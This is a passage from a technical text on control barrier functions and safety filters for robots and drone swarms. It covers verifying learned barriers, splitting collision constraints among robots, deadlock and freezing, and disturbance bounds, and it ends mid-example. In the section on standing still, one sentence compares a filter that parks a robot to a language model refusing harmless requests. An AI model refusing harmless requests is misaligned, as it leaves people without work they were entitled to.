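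The number of state variables still has the largest effect on how long checking takes. A network with 20 neurons in six dimensions took about 5,000 times as long to check as one with 32 neurons in two dimensions. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the work of checking by adding a penalty to the training loss that favours networks with fewer regions along the boundary.

Vertovec and colleagues give up exactness to check larger networks and networks with smooth activation functions. They divide the state space into small cells and calculate bounds on h, its gradient and the dynamics throughout each cell. Suppose in one cell of a one-dimensional system, h is at least 0.5, its slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x′ lies between −0.4 and 0.1. Then h′ is at least −0.48. With α = 1, h′ + h is at least 0.02, so the barrier condition holds throughout the cell.

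If x′ could be as low as −0.5, the same calculation would give −0.1. That does not prove a violation, because the steepest slope and the lowest velocity may occur at different states, so the computer splits the cell and tries again with tighter bounds. Vertovec and colleagues use bounds that vary linearly across a cell, which are tighter than the constant bounds used here, and a graphics processor can check many cells at once. In their experiments, this method verified larger networks than SMT solvers could. However, halving a cell along every axis produces 4 cells in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, so the method still takes a lot of computation if most of a high-dimensional space needs fine cells.

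### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee allows some violations but limits how common they can be. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 independent random states after training and finds that the barrier condition holds at all of them. If 0.1% of states violated the condition, the chance of this result would be about 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the violating fraction is below 0.1%. This calculation does not depend on the number of state dimensions.

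The fraction of states that violate the condition depends on the distribution from which the engineer drew them. As with learned value functions, the violations may cluster near the edge of the safe set, where a filter often acts. If a strip along the edge contains 1% of the states and all the violations, an overall violation rate of 0.1% means that one in ten states in the strip violates the condition.

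Qin and colleagues derive a similar bound for whole trajectories, which depends on the number of training trajectories, the margin γ and how flexible the networks are. They acknowledge that it covers only trajectories drawn from the training distribution, not the new ones that arise when the learned controller runs. To address this, they repeatedly run the current controller, collect new trajectories and retrain. They report that once this process settles, the training trajectories and those the controller produces have nearly the same distribution.

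Testing the finished controller directly avoids this mismatch. If 3,000 independent runs all finish without a collision, the same calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such runs end in a collision. This result holds only for the nominal controller, starting states, surroundings and run length used in the test, whereas a verified barrier works for any nominal controller and for all future time, as long as the model is right.

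### Is an unverified barrier more than a monitor?

One objection to a learned barrier without a proof is that it is only a monitor, a network that estimates danger and may be wrong. If it overestimates h at a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter lets the system enter that state. Putting the estimate into a quadratic program doesn't correct the error. So and colleagues accept this objection and say they cannot claim any safety guarantee for a learned barrier until the barrier condition has been verified.

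The learned filter changes the system's actions as well as monitoring the system, so it can prevent accidents even without a proof. In the quadcopter tests, it left far fewer unsafe starting states than the other methods. For a machine with 12 or 16 state variables, the realistic alternative may be an unverified hand-designed barrier or no filter at all. But because the filter overrides the nominal controller, it can also mistakenly replace a safe action with an unsafe one. The case for using it therefore depends on how often the complete system fails in tests with and without the filter.

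The networks that perform well are still much larger than those that researchers can verify. The F-16 barrier used three layers of 256 smooth neurons and 16 state variables, whereas the largest spacecraft barrier that Zhang and colleagues checked had three layers of 32 ReLU neurons and six state variables. Some recent papers also combine a rigorous theorem with an unverified network. Sorensen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of avoiding collisions for a controller that uses the exact time to collision, but they run a controller that uses a network's estimate of that time. Their barrier condition depends on the estimate and its first and second derivatives, so they would need to bound the errors in all three to extend the theorem to the controller they run.

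## Collision avoidance among many robots

When several robots share a floor, each is a moving obstacle to the others. A robot's safety depends on the others' braking as well as its own, so a safety filter for a group has to divide the work of avoiding collisions among the robots.

### How fast two robots may approach each other

Let r be the distance between two robots and c their closing speed, the rate at which r shrinks. The robots must stay at least D apart, and robot i can brake at up to aᵢ. If both brake fully, c falls at the rate aᵢ + aⱼ, so they stop approaching after c²/(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)) metres. This distance has to fit into the gap r − D, which gives

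c ≤ √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(r − D)).

This is the braking car's stopping rule with two sets of brakes. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived it and used the difference between the two sides as the pair's barrier function:

h = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(r − D)) − c.

Suppose two robots can each brake at 1 m/s² and are 1 m farther apart than the minimum distance D. The limit allows them to close at √(2·2·1) = 2 m/s. If only one of them brakes, they are still closing at √(2² − 2·1·1), or about 1.4 m/s, when they reach D. If D is the distance at which their bodies touch, they collide at that speed. The limit is therefore safe only if both robots brake.

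The barrier condition says how much braking the pair needs at each moment. Wang and colleagues require h′ ≥ −γh³, where the constant γ does the job of the earlier α. Let uᵢ be robot i's acceleration away from robot j, and uⱼ the reverse. The condition then becomes

uᵢ + uⱼ ≥ R,  with R = (aᵢ + aⱼ)·c/√(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(r − D)) − s²/r − γh³.

Here, s is the robots' sideways speed relative to each other. Sideways motion reduces R because robots that are moving past each other stop getting closer even without braking. In the example, with γ = 1 and no sideways motion, R is zero at a closing speed of 1 m/s, about 1.4 m/s² at 1.5 m/s, and 2 m/s² at the limit, where both robots must brake fully.

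### One program for all, or one for each

A central computer can solve one quadratic program for the whole group. The solution changes the robots' intended accelerations as little as possible in total while satisfying one constraint per pair of robots and each robot's own limits. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, from 45 for ten robots to 4,950 for 100.

To let each robot run its own program, Wang and colleagues split each pair's constraint in proportion to braking ability. Robot i ensures that

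uᵢ ≥ R·aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ),

and robot j does the same with its own share. Adding the two inequalities gives the original constraint, so neither robot needs to know what the other is about to do. The proportions matter when the robots differ. If one can brake at 0.5 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s², R can be as high as 2.5 m/s². An equal split would then ask 1.25 m/s² of the weaker robot, which is impossible, whereas the proportional split never asks more of either robot than it can deliver for a single pair.

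Each robot has to measure the other's relative position and velocity, and the formula also contains the other's braking limit, which the robot may not know. Wang and colleagues prove that underestimating this limit is safe in a variant of this split. The robot starts by assuming the other has the weakest brakes in the group, and raises its estimate when it sees the other accelerate harder. If two robots underestimate each other, both brake more than necessary.

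The robots can use different values of γ, because the pair behaves as if it used a weighted average of the two. In simulation, a robot with a larger γ drove straight to its goal while the other went around it. Wang and colleagues suggest using this to give some vehicles priority, as traffic does for an ambulance.

A robot can also ignore distant robots. Let A be the pair's combined braking limit and V their combined top speed. If the gap r − D is at least

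(∛(2A/γ) + V)²/(2A),

then γh³ is at least 2A, while h cannot fall faster than 2A even if both robots accelerate straight at each other. The constraint therefore holds whatever they do. For robots that brake at 1 m/s² and travel at up to 0.5 m/s, with γ = 1, this gap is about 1.7 m. Since only so many robots fit within a given radius, the size of each robot's program stops growing with the group.

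### Trials on real robots

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four robots: a Magellan Pro, 41 cm wide with acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², and three Khepera IIIs, each 13 cm wide with acceleration limited to 2 m/s². A motion-capture system tracked their positions. The nominal controllers sent each robot straight to the opposite corner of a rectangle and ignored the others. Near the middle, the Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going, and all four reached their goals without colliding. They reported only one run, so the test doesn't establish a collision rate.

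The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, regularly uses the method. Researchers elsewhere upload programs that drive up to 20 small wheeled robots around an arena of 130 by 90 cm. A server filters every robot's commands by default, because a careless or malicious user could otherwise damage the robots (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, *The Robotarium*, 2016). In one test, ten robots swapped places with the filter running. In another, a team from the University of Texas at Dallas had six robots form a hexagon. Their algorithm treated the robots as points and had no collision avoidance, so the team relied on the filter to prevent collisions.

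The filter treats these robots as able to set their velocity directly, which makes the problem much easier. The barrier is the squared distance between two robots minus D², and a robot that stops never causes a violation. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) note in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that zero velocity for every robot always satisfies the pairwise constraints, so those constraints can never contradict each other. Robots that need distance to stop cannot rely on this solution.

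With D set to 8 cm and a neighbourhood radius of 20 cm, a robot can have at most 26 neighbours. This limit reduces computation time.

| Robots | Pairs | Central program | One program per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.6 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 780 | 11.6 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 100 | 4,950 | 78.0 ms | 5.4 ms |

At 78 ms, the central program could update only about 13 times a second, while the tracking camera updates 30 times a second. The last column is an estimate for robots computing in parallel. The researchers ran all the small programs on one computer and divided the total time by the number of robots.

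Users may switch the filter off if their program scores well enough in 50 simulated runs with random errors in motion, starting positions and camera readings. The score depends on the kinetic energy that robots lose in collisions, so a program with a few gentle bumps can pass. The second Robotarium paper explains why such testing cannot replace a filter in a laboratory that runs continuously. If each experiment had a 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 300 experiments would be 95%.

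### Learned barriers for large groups

For drones with more complicated dynamics, Qin and colleagues trained a barrier and a controller together. Each drone's networks take its own state and the states of nearby drones, whose number and order keep changing. Because a network normally needs a fixed number of inputs, theirs process each neighbour separately and keep only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours. The size of the result doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, and their order doesn't affect it.

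The rate of change of a drone's barrier function depends on its neighbours' motion as well as its own. Qin and colleagues estimate this rate from successive states while all the drones follow the controllers being trained, so each drone learns to rely on the others' behaviour. They prove that the whole group is safe if every drone meets its own barrier condition at every state.

The networks were trained with 8 drones and copied to as many as 1,024, in a space enlarged to keep the density similar. Before each action, a drone checked the learned condition and adjusted the action if the condition did not hold. Success was measured as the share of time each drone kept a safe distance, averaged over all drones.

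| Drones in the simulated maze | Safe time with the adjustment | Safe time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% |
| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% |

With 1,024 drones, 99.56% means that at a typical moment four or five drones were too close to another drone or an obstacle. The figure does not measure how many drones ever collided. The barrier is unverified, so it does not guarantee complete safety. The method's advantage is speed. A run with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, compared with more than 70 hours, by the paper's estimate, for a hand-designed barrier method that simulates a backup manoeuvre at every step.

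### When the constraints clash

The pairwise limit relies on both robots braking, but a robot with two neighbours may be unable to brake for both. Suppose three robots are in a narrow corridor, each able to accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The middle one is standing still, and the others approach from either side at 2 m/s with 1 m to spare. Both pairs are within their limits, but each limit relies on the middle robot accelerating away at 1 m/s², which it cannot do in both directions at once. If it stays still, both neighbours reach it at about 1.4 m/s, even at full braking. The intersection of pairwise safe sets may therefore not be controlled invariant, even when each set is.

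Splitting the constraints between robots can create conflicting requirements even when a collision is easy to avoid. If each pair needs only 1 m/s² in total, equal shares require the middle robot to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² to the left and to the right at once. A central program would keep the middle robot still and have the outer robots do all the braking, which they are able to do.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, study this problem for drones with three controls each. Eight drones have 24 controls and 28 pairwise constraints, while 100 drones have 300 controls and 4,950 constraints. By Farkas' lemma, linear constraints are contradictory exactly when some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels all the controls and leaves a false statement. For the middle robot, adding u ≥ 0.5 and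 −u ≥ 0.5 gives 0 ≥ 1. Zhong and colleagues argue that adding drones creates more combinations in which the controls cancel.

Pairwise collision constraints conflict because robots have limited acceleration and each handles its share of the constraints separately, not simply because there are many of them. If robots could accelerate without limit in any direction, they could satisfy all the constraints at once by accelerating hard enough away from a common point.

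Their remedy is to add a constraint that steers the drones towards situations in which the coefficients have the same sign, because nonnegative weights cannot make nonzero coefficients of the same sign cancel. They report that this greatly reduced the number of unsolvable programs in dense simulated traffic, but it does not rule them out. When a robot's program has no solution, the robot usually brakes to a stop. This may fail for robots that need distance to stop, as in the corridor, and it can leave the group in a deadlock.

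### Robots with unequal capabilities

Robots differ in which directions they can accelerate, as well as in how hard they can brake. A car cannot move sideways, and some vehicles cannot reverse, so a robot with strong brakes may still be unable to accelerate in the direction needed to avoid a neighbour. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate how strongly each robot can accelerate away from the other at that moment. If a pair must accelerate apart at 2 m/s² and one robot can provide only 0.5 m/s², its share can be at most 25%. Within these limits, the robot that can more easily get back on course takes a larger share.

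They tested this in simulation with equal numbers of five types of vehicle, from robots that can move in any direction to cars that can only go forward. The robots crossed an 11-metre square to random goals in 50 trials for each team size. In teams of ten, 97.4% of the robots reached their goals, and there were an average of 0.1 violations of the safety distance per trial. The next table gives the averages for 30 robots.

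| Method | Reached the goal | Violations per trial | Mean depth of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares based on capability | 89.6% | 5.1 | 1.8 cm |
| Barriers that assume every robot can move in any direction | 29.9% | 25.2 | 26.4 cm |
| Navigation without a filter | 87.1% | 59.7 | 27.9 cm |
| Neighbours treated as worst-case obstacles | 1.0% | 1.4 | 4.6 cm |

The safety distance includes a buffer, so a violation isn't necessarily a collision. Violations still occurred, although the theorem of Kim and colleagues rules them out if every robot's program always has a solution. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot's program had no solution 3.48% of the time. Their method reduced this to 1.92%, and reduced the rate for the forward-only vehicles from 13.47% to 6.62%. The remaining failures can arise when a robot must satisfy constraints from several neighbours at once, which a better split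 within each pair cannot fix. In a trial with five real robots, the more manoeuvrable ones swung wider, as intended, but the trial was too small to estimate a failure rate.

### Uncertain positions

A filter that uses measured positions as if they were exact can let robots collide. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) reports a simulation in which six robots swapped places with random errors in their measured positions and motion. Two of them collided under the ordinary filter.

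Their own filter requires each pair's barrier condition to hold with at least a chosen probability σ, given known bounds on the errors. In effect, it replaces the measured separation with a more conservative estimate. The constraint remains linear, so a quadratic program can still handle it. Setting σ = 1 covers the worst possible error, but makes the robots move very cautiously.

The probability σ applies to a single time step, so the guarantee weakens over many steps. If errors at different steps are independent, a σ of 0.9 guarantees only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, over 50 steps. To guarantee 90% over 1,000 steps, σ would have to be about 0.9999. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such a setting may be too cautious and apply σ to each step instead. The filter did much better in practice than this bound. With σ = 0.9, the robots had no collisions in 50 random trials, and neither did 11 simulated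 drones that formed a series of letters with position errors of up to 20 cm.

### Robots that do not run the filter

When a robot meets a vehicle that has no filter, the robot must avoid the collision on its own. If the other vehicle keeps a constant velocity, only the robot's braking can reduce the closing speed, and the limit becomes c ≤ √(2aᵢ(r − D)). In the opening example, this lowers the permitted closing speed from 2 m/s to about 1.4 m/s. If the other vehicle may accelerate towards the robot, aᵢ − aⱼ replaces aᵢ in the limit. If the two have equal acceleration limits, this difference is zero, so no closing speed is safe.

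Luo and colleagues tested the milder case with seven robots, two of which ignored the others. The other five treated these two as moving obstacles, using their measured velocities with a margin for error. There were no collisions, although one robot made a long detour. The five knew which two robots would not cooperate. A robot that mistakes an uncooperative robot for a partner will make only its own share of the avoidance maneuver, and the other robot will not make the rest.

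A robot that treats every neighbour as hostile does not need to work out which ones are, but in tests by Kim and colleagues with 30 robots, this approach almost stopped the team, and only 1% reached their goals. The Robotarium avoids having to choose between treating all robots as hostile and telling them apart, because its own server filters every command. In a University of Illinois experiment, users programmed one robot to prevent the others from meeting, and the Robotarium's filter still handled collision avoidance. This arrangement requires one operator to control every machine, which is possible in a laboratory or a warehouse but not on a public road.

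## Deadlock, freezing and excessive caution

Robots can avoid every collision and still fail to reach their goals. In a deadlock, the nominal controller commands motion towards the goal and the safety filter cancels it. A robot freezes when it predicts that nearby people or vehicles might go almost anywhere, so it finds no safe path and stays still. A filter is conservative when its safe set is smaller than necessary, so it rejects actions that would have been safe. Better predictions can end freezing, and a larger safe set reduces conservatism, but a deadlock can persist despite both.

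### A robot stuck behind a disc

Suppose a robot sets its own velocity and its goal is the origin. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 m centred at (3, 0). The nominal velocity is −x, where x is the robot's position, so the robot heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. It starts at (6, 0), with the disc directly between it and the goal.

Let h be the distance to the disc, with α = 1, so the robot may approach the disc at no more than h metres per second. At the start, the nominal controller commands 6 m/s and the filter limits this to 2 m/s. The gap shrinks as 2e^(−t), and the robot approaches (4, 0). The nominal velocity there, (−4, 0), points straight into the disc. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the disc, which is all of it, so the robot stays 4 m from its goal. The safe set already contains every point outside the disc, so an overly small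 safe set is not the cause.

A small sideways push frees the robot. Let φ be its angle around the disc, measured from (4, 0). Part of the nominal velocity now runs along the edge, and the filter leaves that part alone, which gives

φ′ = 3 sin φ.

A small angle therefore grows about twentyfold per second. After a 1 cm push, the robot slides around the disc for about 1.9 seconds, until the disc no longer blocks its straight path to the goal, and then drives there.

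Suppose the disc is replaced with a wall 20 m long, whose face runs along x₁ = 4 and is centred on (4, 0). If a push moves the robot to (4, 1), its nominal velocity is (−4, −1). The filter removes the −4 and leaves the −1, so the robot slides back to (4, 0). This is the point on the wall nearest the goal, so sliding either way from it takes the robot farther from the goal, whereas on the disc the same point is the farthest from the goal, so sliding either way brings the robot closer.

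In general, if the edge has radius of curvature R at the stopping point and the goal is D metres away, a small sideways displacement grows at the rate D/R − 1, which is 3 for the disc and −1 for the wall. With this nominal controller, a robot stopped at a disc never stays stuck after a small push, because D is more than 2R whenever the goal lies outside the disc, so the rate is positive.

### Standstills that attract

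With other controllers, even a disc can trap a robot. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* for the program that combines a barrier condition with a relaxed Lyapunov condition. They used the Lyapunov function V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2, which makes the controller prioritise reducing x₁ over x₂. The obstacle was a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), and robots approaching from above stopped on top of it, at (0, 4.5). Sliding round the disc would have raised V at first, so the controller opposed that motion. Even a robot that started well to one side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

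They proved that such a standstill is stable if V curves more strongly than c·h, where c is the ratio of V's gradient to h's at that point. In their example, the curvature along the edge is 6 for V and 3 for c·h. The printed theorem requires the inequality in every direction, which the example does not satisfy, but only the direction along the edge matters because the barrier condition already controls motion towards the obstacle.

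Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analysed filters like the one in the first example. When such a filter is overriding the nominal controller, h′ equals −α(h). At a standstill h′ is zero, so h is also zero and the robot is on the boundary of the safe set. They also proved that the location of a standstill does not depend on h or α, so an engineer cannot remove it by changing how early the filter brakes. In the plane, a steep enough α rules out endless cycles, but in three dimensions they constructed a system that circles forever on the surface of a ball for any α.

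For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the number of standstills is odd, apart from borderline cases, so there is always at least one. The disc in the first example has one. The 20 m wall, with rounded ends, has three: the stable one in the middle and an unstable one at each end. A robot just inside either unstable standstill slides to the middle, and one just outside goes round the wall.

### Why some starts always fail

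Continuous feedback rules in general have this problem, not only those based on barrier functions. Suppose such a rule could steer a robot to a stable goal from every point outside an obstacle, and that robots start on a closed loop around the obstacle, each following the rule and ignoring the others. Robots that start close together stay close together over any fixed time, so the loop bends and stretches but never breaks. Eventually all the robots would be near the goal, forming a small loop beside the obstacle. But the loop cannot get there without crossing the obstacle, just as a rubber band around a post cannot come off sideways. Some robot must therefore hit the obstacle or never reach the goal.

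With the disc, the only starting points that fail lie on the line directly behind it. That line has no area, so a robot with any noise in its motion will almost certainly get past. A whole region of starting points fails with the wall. A designer who wants a continuous rule can therefore only try to make the standstills unstable. The argument does not apply to a rule with a sudden jump, such as one that always sends a robot directly behind the disc to its left.

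### Deadlock among robots as a balance of forces

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied groups in which each robot runs its own filter and must stay at least a distance D from the others. Let pᵢ be robot i's position and ûᵢ its nominal velocity. The filter's output is

uᵢ = ûᵢ − ½ Σ μᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other robots. The multiplier μᵢⱼ is never negative, and it is zero unless the constraint with robot j is limiting robot i. In a deadlock uᵢ is zero, so

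ûᵢ = ½ Σ μᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ).

Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces, in which the pushes from robots exactly D away cancel the goal's pull on the robot. Robots farther away exert no force, so a deadlock requires at least one pair at exactly the minimum distance, which puts the group on the boundary of its safe set.

Two robots running the filter provably always deadlock if they start on the line through their goals and each goal lies beyond the other robot. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because neither controller ever produces a sideways velocity. Three identical robots also provably deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and must cross to the opposite side. In an experiment, three real Khepera robots running the filter deadlocked, and someone had to intervene.

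The equation also explains why a small push may not free three robots. When they stand in a triangle, each touching the other two, each robot's neighbours lie in directions 60° apart. Because the multipliers can take any nonnegative values, the filter cancels every nominal velocity that points between those two directions, so a small change in the direction of the goal makes no difference. With only two robots, the filter cancels a nominal velocity completely only if it points exactly at the other robot.

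Larger groups can deadlock in many more ways. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) represents each touching pair of robots as an edge in a graph, which gives at most 2^(number of pairs) patterns. This is 8 for three robots and about 35 trillion for ten, although many are geometrically impossible.

Grover and colleagues' algorithm for resolving deadlock runs the ordinary filter until the robots deadlock. A second controller then uses the known geometry to move them out of the set of deadlocked states while keeping them safely apart, after which they can continue to their goals. For example, two robots facing each other can circle at distance D until neither blocks the other. Each robot computes its own part of the motion. The researchers proved that the robots reach their goals, and tested the algorithm on two and three robots in simulation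 and on real Khepera robots.

### What each remedy gives up

Random perturbations are the simplest remedy, but they come without any guarantee. A push of a millionth of a metre frees the robot from the disc within about five seconds, but escaping the middle of the 20 m wall would take a push of nearly 10 m. Grover and colleagues avoided perturbations because robots that escape a deadlock this way may fall back into it.

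A rotation rule, such as always passing obstacles on the same side, prevents the robot from choosing the shorter way round and may only move the point where it gets stuck. If the robot at the disc adds a constant anticlockwise velocity of 1.5 m/s along the edge, its angle obeys φ′ = 3 sin φ + 1.5. The standstill moves from 0° to −30°, so the robot from (6, 0) gets past but a robot arriving from another direction gets stuck. Reis and colleagues instead rotated the Lyapunov function whenever its gradient was about to line up with that of the barrier. In their simulations, all the robots that had previously got stuck reached the goal. Their theorem rules out standstills on the boundary but does not prove that every robot arrives, and it requires a machine that can control its motion in every direction.

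Fixed priorities break a tie by setting in advance which robot goes first. The robots must agree on the order, and if the first one breaks down, the others may wait for it indefinitely. Planning ahead needs more computation and a model of what the other robots will do. In Safari and Hoagg's trials with a single robot, planning ahead raised the share of completed journeys to 88%, at least double the share without it.

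*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) replaces the fixed order with a preference. The robots drive along straight corridors that cross, and a central computer chooses all the accelerations with one quadratic program. A yielding matrix adds a term to the program's objective that favours accelerating one robot of a pair more than the other. If every robot has stopped before the crossing, the barrier condition does not restrict their accelerations, because a small increase from zero speed adds almost nothing to the stopping distance. The nominal controllers all output forward accelerations, and the yielding term makes the preferred robot move, so a complete standstill is impossible.

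In simulations, two robots started 30 m from the crossing and crossed without a collision in every case shown. The yielding robot arrived later, and weighting yielding more heavily relative to the nominal controllers increased its travel time. When the preferred robot braked to a halt 10 m before the crossing, the other robot went first, which a fixed order would not have allowed. The method gives up decentralized control. It also gives up some space, because the program used a 4 m margin for robots with a 1 m radius.

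Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, need neither a central computer nor communication. Each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed, according to a decision variable z. Positive values speed it up and negative values slow it down. In simplified form,

τz′ = −ρz + tanh(g·e),

where τ and ρ are constants. The evidence e is positive if the robot is on course to reach the crossing first and negative if it is on course to arrive later. The gain g grows with the size of z.

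In a tie, e and z are both zero and no robot gives way. If one robot gains a slight lead, z rises, the robot speeds up, and the lead grows. The damping term −ρz suppresses this feedback when a conflict is mild, but the feedback outweighs the damping once a collision becomes likely. The tie is then unstable, like the standstill at the disc, and tiny differences between the robots determine which goes first.

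Sinhmar and colleagues tested their method in 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, and every robot reached its goal without violating the safety distance. If the runs are independent, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of such runs would fail. The best of the other methods had a much lower success rate, which fell as the groups grew. Filters based on control barrier functions did worse still, and their average minimum separation was below the safety distance. Sinhmar and colleagues also ran two trials with six real robots, whose starting positions each differed by at most 2.5 cm between trials. One robot passed first in one trial and last in the other, so the method does not produce a predictable order.

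The guarantee also holds only if every robot uses the method, and it doesn't cover head-on encounters. Two robots facing each other on the same line can't get past each other by changing speed, and Grover and colleagues proved that this case always ends in deadlock. A separate planner has to find new paths for them.

### Freezing in a crowd

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause studied freezing in dense crowds in 2010. If a robot knows only that a person can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction, then after one second the person could be anywhere within 1.5 m of their starting point. For a person who starts in the middle of a corridor 3 m wide, this region spans the corridor's full width, and a robot that must avoid all of it cannot get past. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls the growth of such predicted regions an "uncertainty explosion".

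More accurate predictions of each person's path do not always solve the problem. If four people walk abreast down the corridor, a robot finds no gap even with perfect predictions of where each would go in its absence. In practice, people make room for one another and often for a robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* therefore concludes that a robot in a dense crowd needs a model of how everyone avoids collisions together. One such model, interacting Gaussian processes, assumes that people and robots cooperate to create paths for one another.

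Assuming that people will make room lets the robot head for a gap that doesn't exist yet, but it gives up protection against people who don't cooperate. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes alternatives that rely less on guessing what people will do. In a narrow passage, a robot can wait out of the way until an approaching person has passed. It can also ask people to let it into a room or between two people who are talking.

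### Measuring conservatism

A robot can also be too cautious when nothing around it is uncertain. Suppose a robot at (−6, 1.5) is moving right at 5 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction. A disc of radius 1 m is centred at the origin. If the robot keeps going straight, it misses the disc by half a metre.

A common barrier function uses the distance to the nearest point of the obstacle. Trende and Ögren (2025), in *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this treats the obstacle as a flat wall through that point. Here the robot is 5.2 m from the wall and approaching it at 4.9 m/s, so it would need 5.9 m to stop. This makes h about −0.7, so the filter treats a harmless state as unsafe. A wall parallel to the robot's path would also keep it away from the disc. The robot is half a metre from that wall and not approaching it, so any speed is safe.

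Trende and Ögren let the filter select the wall's orientation together with the control at each step. The filter may switch to a new wall only if h is at least zero for that wall, which preserves the safety guarantee. In their simulations, this reduced the average gap between the desired and filtered controls by a factor of 12, and the robots completed the test problems faster. The method requires more computation, since a simple version solves one quadratic program for each candidate orientation.

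The size of this gap measures conservatism only when the filters being compared work with the same nominal controller, because a filter that stops a reckless driver can make large corrections without being too cautious. The share of the viability kernel that a safe set leaves out, such as the 40% excluded by the four-second rule for the braking car, does not depend on the driver. But computing this share requires knowing the kernel, and it gives states the robot never visits the same weight as those it needs every day. Success rates and travel times measure what the user cares about, but they combine the effects of conservatism, deadlock and poor planning.

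### When standing still is acceptable

A filter could score perfectly on safety by keeping the robot parked, so some argue that a system must also make progress to count as successful. Sinhmar and colleagues accordingly count a run as successful only if the robots reach their destinations without colliding. The same objection applies to a language model that refuses harmless requests.

Stopping the machine when the filter can find no better action is usually defended on the grounds that people can rescue a stuck robot but can't undo a collision. In Rostomyan and colleagues' design, if one robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge and waits. This is right even though the second robot may never finish its journey, because driving on would risk a collision. In Safari and Hoagg's trials, the filter with a backup set prevented every safety violation but left the robot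 stuck in more than half the journeys. That is a good trade-off in a warehouse where a worker can restart the robot, but a poor one on a distant planet where nobody can reach it.

Freezing keeps a system safe only where stopping is harmless. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block an emergency team. The forbidden set is incomplete in such cases because it omits states in which the machine is stationary in a dangerous place. Adding these states makes the filter account for the danger of stopping, but also shrinks the viability kernel.

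If delay is dangerous, the designer can add a clock to the state and treat missing the deadline as a forbidden state. Progress then becomes a safety requirement, and the filter must reject any action that would leave the robot unable to arrive in time. This requires a barrier function that accounts for the whole route to the goal, which is much harder to find than one that accounts only for stopping distance.

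## What remains of the guarantee when the model is wrong

A safety filter uses a model of the machine to calculate how fast h will fall, but no model is exact. Wind, worn brakes and late sensor readings all make the true rate differ from the calculated one. Some errors take the system only slightly past the edge of the safe set, by an amount the engineer can calculate beforehand, but others can take it much further.

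### How far a disturbance can push the system

Suppose the filter's controls would give h′ ≥ −αh if the model were exact, and a disturbance lowers the true rate by at most δ. Then

h′ ≥ −αh − δ.

Let k = h + δ/α. Since k and h differ by a constant, they change at the same rate, and the inequality becomes k′ ≥ −αk. The exponential argument used earlier for h now applies to k, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt) − (δ/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

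If the system starts in the safe set, h never falls below −δ/α. If it starts with h below that level, h eventually rises to at least about −δ/α. The slightly larger set where h ≥ −δ/α is forward invariant, and it gets closer to the original set as the disturbance gets smaller. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) describe this property as input-to-state safety in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*.

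Suppose a drone sets its own velocity and must not cross a line on the ground, while the wind pushes it towards the line at 1 m/s. The drone can end up at most 2 m over the line with α = 0.5, or 0.5 m with α = 2. At either distance, the filter commands 1 m/s back towards safety, which exactly cancels the wind. An engineer who knows δ can therefore draw the filter's line that far inside the real one. Kolathaya and Ames note that adding such a buffer was already standard practice, but that the literature offered no way to estimate its size.

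Xu and colleagues show that the original safe set stays invariant without a buffer if the disturbance vanishes at the set's edge and is small enough just outside it.

A larger α reduces the breach but, as with the braking car, requires more accurate measurements. If the drone's sensor overestimates its distance from the line by 10 cm, the filter lets it approach 0.05 m/s too fast with α = 0.5, and 2 m/s too fast with α = 20. A larger α also lets the drone fly faster near the line, so δ increases if the disturbance grows with speed.

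### When the bound fails

The bound requires δ to limit the disturbance's effect on h everywhere the system might go, including just outside the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which the disturbance itself is bounded but its effect is not:

x′ = −x + x²u, with x to stay at or below 2.

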